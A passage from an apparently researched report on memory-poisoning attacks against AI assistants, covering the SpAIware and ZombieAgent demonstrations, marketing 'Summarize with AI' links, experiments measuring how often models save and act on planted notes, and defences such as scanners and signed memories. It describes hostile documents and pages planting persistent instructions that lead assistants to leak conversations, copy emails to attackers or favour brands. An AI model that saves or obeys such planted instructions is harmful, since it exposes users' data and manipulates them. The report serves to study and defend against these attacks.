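Nobody else appears to have reproduced LayerX's forged request, but there is much more evidence about planted notes in general. In most of it, an assistant read a hostile document, web page or prompt and saved what it found there to memory.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT

In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outsiders could plant notes in ChatGPT's memory. As he explained on his blog, Embrace the Red, he had ChatGPT read a Google document containing a list of instructions, and every bullet point became a memory. An uploaded image worked too. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT at first would not save anything from them, and his two workarounds worked only some of the time. He could also store dozens of false notes at once, or delete all the real ones.

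OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability. The label has some merit, since the model itself saved the memory and better training might have prevented that. But an outsider had changed data in a user's account, which Rehberger reasonably considered a security problem.

The next month he sent OpenAI a more alarming demonstration, which he later published on Embrace The Red as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A hostile web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT add an invisible image to its answers. To load the image, the macOS app sent a request to the attacker's server, with the user's messages in the address. Because the memory persisted, the leak continued in every new chat.

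OpenAI's September 2024 update to the macOS app stopped it from leaking conversations through images, but websites and documents could still write to memory.

Tenable found another way into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a page could make SearchGPT repeat hostile instructions in its answer to ChatGPT, which then followed them. An attacker could leave the instructions in a comment under a popular article and wait for someone to ask for a summary. Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 30 December 2024 and rated the flaw as medium severity. The advisory still lists no fix, but its last entry is from March 2025, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT today.

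Tenable gave a higher severity rating to ChatGPT's prefilled-prompt links. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), ChatGPT submitted the prompt in such a link as soon as the page loaded, so one click could be enough to save a note. Tenable reported this on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that all users had a fix, but a week later Tenable found the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI said it had added protections based on a label that browsers attach to a request to show whether another site caused it.

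If LayerX's attack used a prefilled link, it got past a protection that OpenAI had added for this problem three months earlier. That makes a prefilled link less likely, but it is still possible because OpenAI's previous fix had failed and Tenable's advisory doesn't mention a test of the July one. Ten days after LayerX's post, Mitchell (2025) reported in *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns* that several of the flaws Tenable had found in ChatGPT were still present in ChatGPT-5.

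The demonstration closest in time to LayerX's came from Radware, another security company, which reported it to OpenAI on 26 September 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026 (Radware, 2026). *ZombieAgent* describes how a file the user shared with ChatGPT could write two lasting rules to its memory. One rule was to look up an email from the attacker before each answer and follow its instructions. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the findings within days, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. So when LayerX published in October, there was probably at least one working way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, whether or not LayerX's attack also worked.

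These demonstrations are good evidence that the attack is possible, and Radware's has the outside confirmation that LayerX's lacks. It is hard to tell from them how often the attack works, because researchers tend to publish the version that succeeded.

### Marketing links in the wild

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to promote themselves by adding entries to AI assistants' memories. Their "Summarize with AI" buttons were links with a prefilled prompt that asked the user's assistant to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

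Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the summary at the top of their post) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and security. All the companies were legitimate businesses. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

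Microsoft counted distinct prompts, so its figures don't show how many emails contained them, how many people clicked, or whether any assistant saved anything. It says the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot assistant no longer worked. Its one example of a saved memory uses an invented website. The researchers may also have missed many buttons that never appeared in an email. The study is therefore good evidence that people want to write to strangers' AI memories and have easy tools for trying, but it doesn't show that they succeed.

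The button also makes a prefilled link less suspicious, because someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" expects an assistant to open and show a summary.

### Experiments on writing, retrieval and use

In 2026, researchers ran several experiments to measure how often planted memories work. For an attack to succeed, the system must save the memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested the first stage on six models with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. They hid an instruction in each document, gave the document to a model with an ordinary question, and checked whether the model saved the memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant told the user, for example by making it favour a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to make an agent do something, such as upload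 the user's files to an outside server.

GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the memories about behaviour and 91.5% of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. These figures reflect a determined attacker's efforts, because the researchers used language models to search for the most effective wording. When they hid the instruction in a fake customer review instead, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the memories about behaviour, and Claude saved none.

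The researchers then opened new conversations without the hostile document. For the table below, they followed the same attacks through all three stages, using questions or tasks related to the planted memory. Each rate counts only attacks that succeeded at the previous stage, so the overall success rate is the product of the three. For GPT-5.5 and memories about behaviour, this is 100% × 95.0% × 61.1% = 58.0%.

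| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | End to end, behaviour | End to end, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 66.0% |

(The three middle columns are for memories about behaviour.)

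Claude acted on few planted memories, almost entirely because it refused to save them. It saved only three out of 100, then acted on all three. This matters for LayerX's claim because a forged request that wrote directly to memory would skip the saving stage, where a cautious model is best at resisting the attack.

The retrieval stage matters less for ChatGPT, which has generally given the model all of a user's saved memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, GPT-5.5's end-to-end rate for behaviour was 54.0%, close to the figure in the table.

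The attack rarely worked when questions were unrelated to the planted memory. End-to-end success was at most 1% for behaviour and 5% for actions when a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. Levy's claim that normal prompts can trigger a planted note is therefore plausible if the note is about code and the user asks for code, but much less so for prompts in general. In the study's simulated software-development tasks, agents with a planted memory carried out or attempted the malicious goal in 17 of 30 runs. That rate is high enough to be dangerous, but well below the certainty LayerX implied.

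The researchers tried 25 attacks that had succeeded in their tests by hand on the ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each assistant saved the planted memory in 24 of the 25 cases. This shows that the results carry over to real products, but it isn't a success rate for attacks in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

*Hidden in Memory* examines one later conversation at a time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted instructions through sequences of up to 60 tasks, using five memory systems that developers can add to an agent. The researchers built 155 sequences and put a hostile instruction once into something the agent read. The instruction might be to email a stranger, recommend a particular hotel or transfer $10.

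They tested four models, all of them on the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with instructions that the researchers had tuned to each memory system, were as follows:

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Acted on (share of later tasks) | Acted on at least once (share of sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
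| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

These columns should not be multiplied together, because the retrieval and action figures already include sequences in which the system stored nothing.

Graphiti did best even though it stored the instruction every time. It keeps a full record of each session but gives the agent only short facts drawn from that record, and these can leave out the instruction. This helps the user, but it looks more like a side effect of the design than an intended defence.

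The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks covered several kinds of work. Agents then acted on the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta they never did. With Memora, they still acted on it at least once in 45% of the runs. An older ChatGPT account might not get the same protection, because much of the drop came from agents retrieving other notes instead of the planted ones, and ChatGPT did not select among its saved memories in that way.

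A test in which a model saves a hostile note but doesn't act on it doesn't prove that the note is harmless, because the model may not have had an opportunity to act. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 model versions with a planted rule to copy emails to an attacker. When the user asked only for a draft email, GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs. When the user supplied the content and asked for the email to be sent, it copied in the attacker in all 20 runs. Leong's email tools were simulated, so these are not rates for any real product.

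### Whether users would notice

Users can reduce the risk by looking through ChatGPT's saved memories and deleting anything odd. A note with instructions for ChatGPT to fetch code from an unfamiliar server would stand out to anyone who read it, and deleting it would end the attack unless copies had spread.

Nobody appears to have measured how often people notice planted notes. Microsoft says that users may not realize anything is wrong and wouldn't know how to check, but offers no data. Indirect evidence suggests that planted notes may be hard to spot. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of the ChatGPT memories it examined were created without a detectable request from the user, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates. Microsoft advises people to delete memories they don't remember creating, but by these figures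 that describes almost all of them, so a planted preference for a brand of accounting software would look like any other entry.

Rehberger called the "Memory updated" notice the main sign of an attack, but if a forged request saved the note without opening a conversation, there might be no notice.

Deleting a planted memory can also fail, because copies of it may remain. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes copied the hostile instruction back into memory in later sessions. In the tuned attacks on A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained the instruction included at least one of these copies. They didn't test ChatGPT, but its separate summary of past conversations could plausibly preserve a planted idea after the user had deleted the original note.

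### Defences for memory

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups existing defences by whether they check a memory when the system writes it, reads it back, or is about to act on it. The most familiar approach is to scan incoming text for hostile instructions.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four scanners designed to detect prompt injection. Their benchmark has 3,240 attacks, which they ran against two agents that used the same model. The best scanner, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. PIGuard caught 38.33%. CommandSans caught 52.33% but flagged 45% of harmless text, and DataFilter caught fewer attacks and flagged more harmless text than CommandSans. Retraining or adapting three of the scanners to memory attacks brought modest gains at best, and PromptArmor got slightly worse.

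Most of the attacks the scanners missed were disguised. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary information. In one of the paper's examples, a document says it is standard procedure to re-enter Wi-Fi credentials on a certain website. The document contains no command for a scanner to find, and an agent may save it as a useful fact. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) says that a poisoned memory is harmless until something activates it, so there may be nothing to detect while it sits in storage.

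Such scanners also inspect only outside content that the model reads. A forged request that wrote directly to ChatGPT's memory would bypass them, and a forged chat message would look like the user's own words.

Rehberger recommended in 2024 that ChatGPT let users approve risky memory changes, and that OpenAI limit how many notes it could add at once. The software has to enforce the approval. Pulipaka and colleagues tried instructing models not to save anything from a document unless the user confirmed it. This cut how often Gemini saved memories about behaviour from 88.6% to zero, but GPT-5.5's rate fell only from 99.8% to 94.6%. More carefully optimized instructions lowered GPT-5.5's rate to 1.2%, but an attack adapted to them raised it to 15.2% and raised Kimi K2.6's from 6.2% to 64.6%.

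Asking users to approve notes would protect against a forged request only if the server also required something the attacker's page couldn't predict, such as a one-time token. Otherwise, the page could forge the approval too. If ChatGPT makes about 95% of its notes without being asked, people would also have the inconvenience of many approval boxes and might stop reading them.

A system that records each memory's source can give a note from a web page less weight than something the user typed. *SMSR* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each note when the system writes it. It also has the model answer several times, with different random notes left out each time, and takes the majority answer. In a test where the agent itself wrote the poisoned note, this cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

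A signature proves only that an authorized part of the system wrote the note. It doesn't prove that the note is true, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out. LayerX's attack would cause a similar problem. A forged request arrives with the user's own login, so a simple record would name the user as the source. The record would need to show that another website had caused the request.

When Radware tested ChatGPT, OpenAI already had some limits on what a stored note could trigger. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat after it had used a connected app such as Gmail, and it couldn't open an attacker's web address from memory. But it could read memory first and use the app afterwards, so Radware planted a rule that sent ChatGPT to an email containing the rest of the instructions.

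Leong tested six defences in 5,040 runs on nine models, and only removing the tool that reads memories back worked reliably. This reduced the attack's success to zero for eight of the nine models but made the memory mostly useless. In further tests, even without the tool, some models found the hostile instruction again in the original document and followed it.

Such limits apply however a note got into memory, including through a forged request, but they work only when the note makes the assistant take an action that the software can block. They don't stop a biased recommendation, which involves no such action, or the attack in LayerX's coding example, where the user runs the script.
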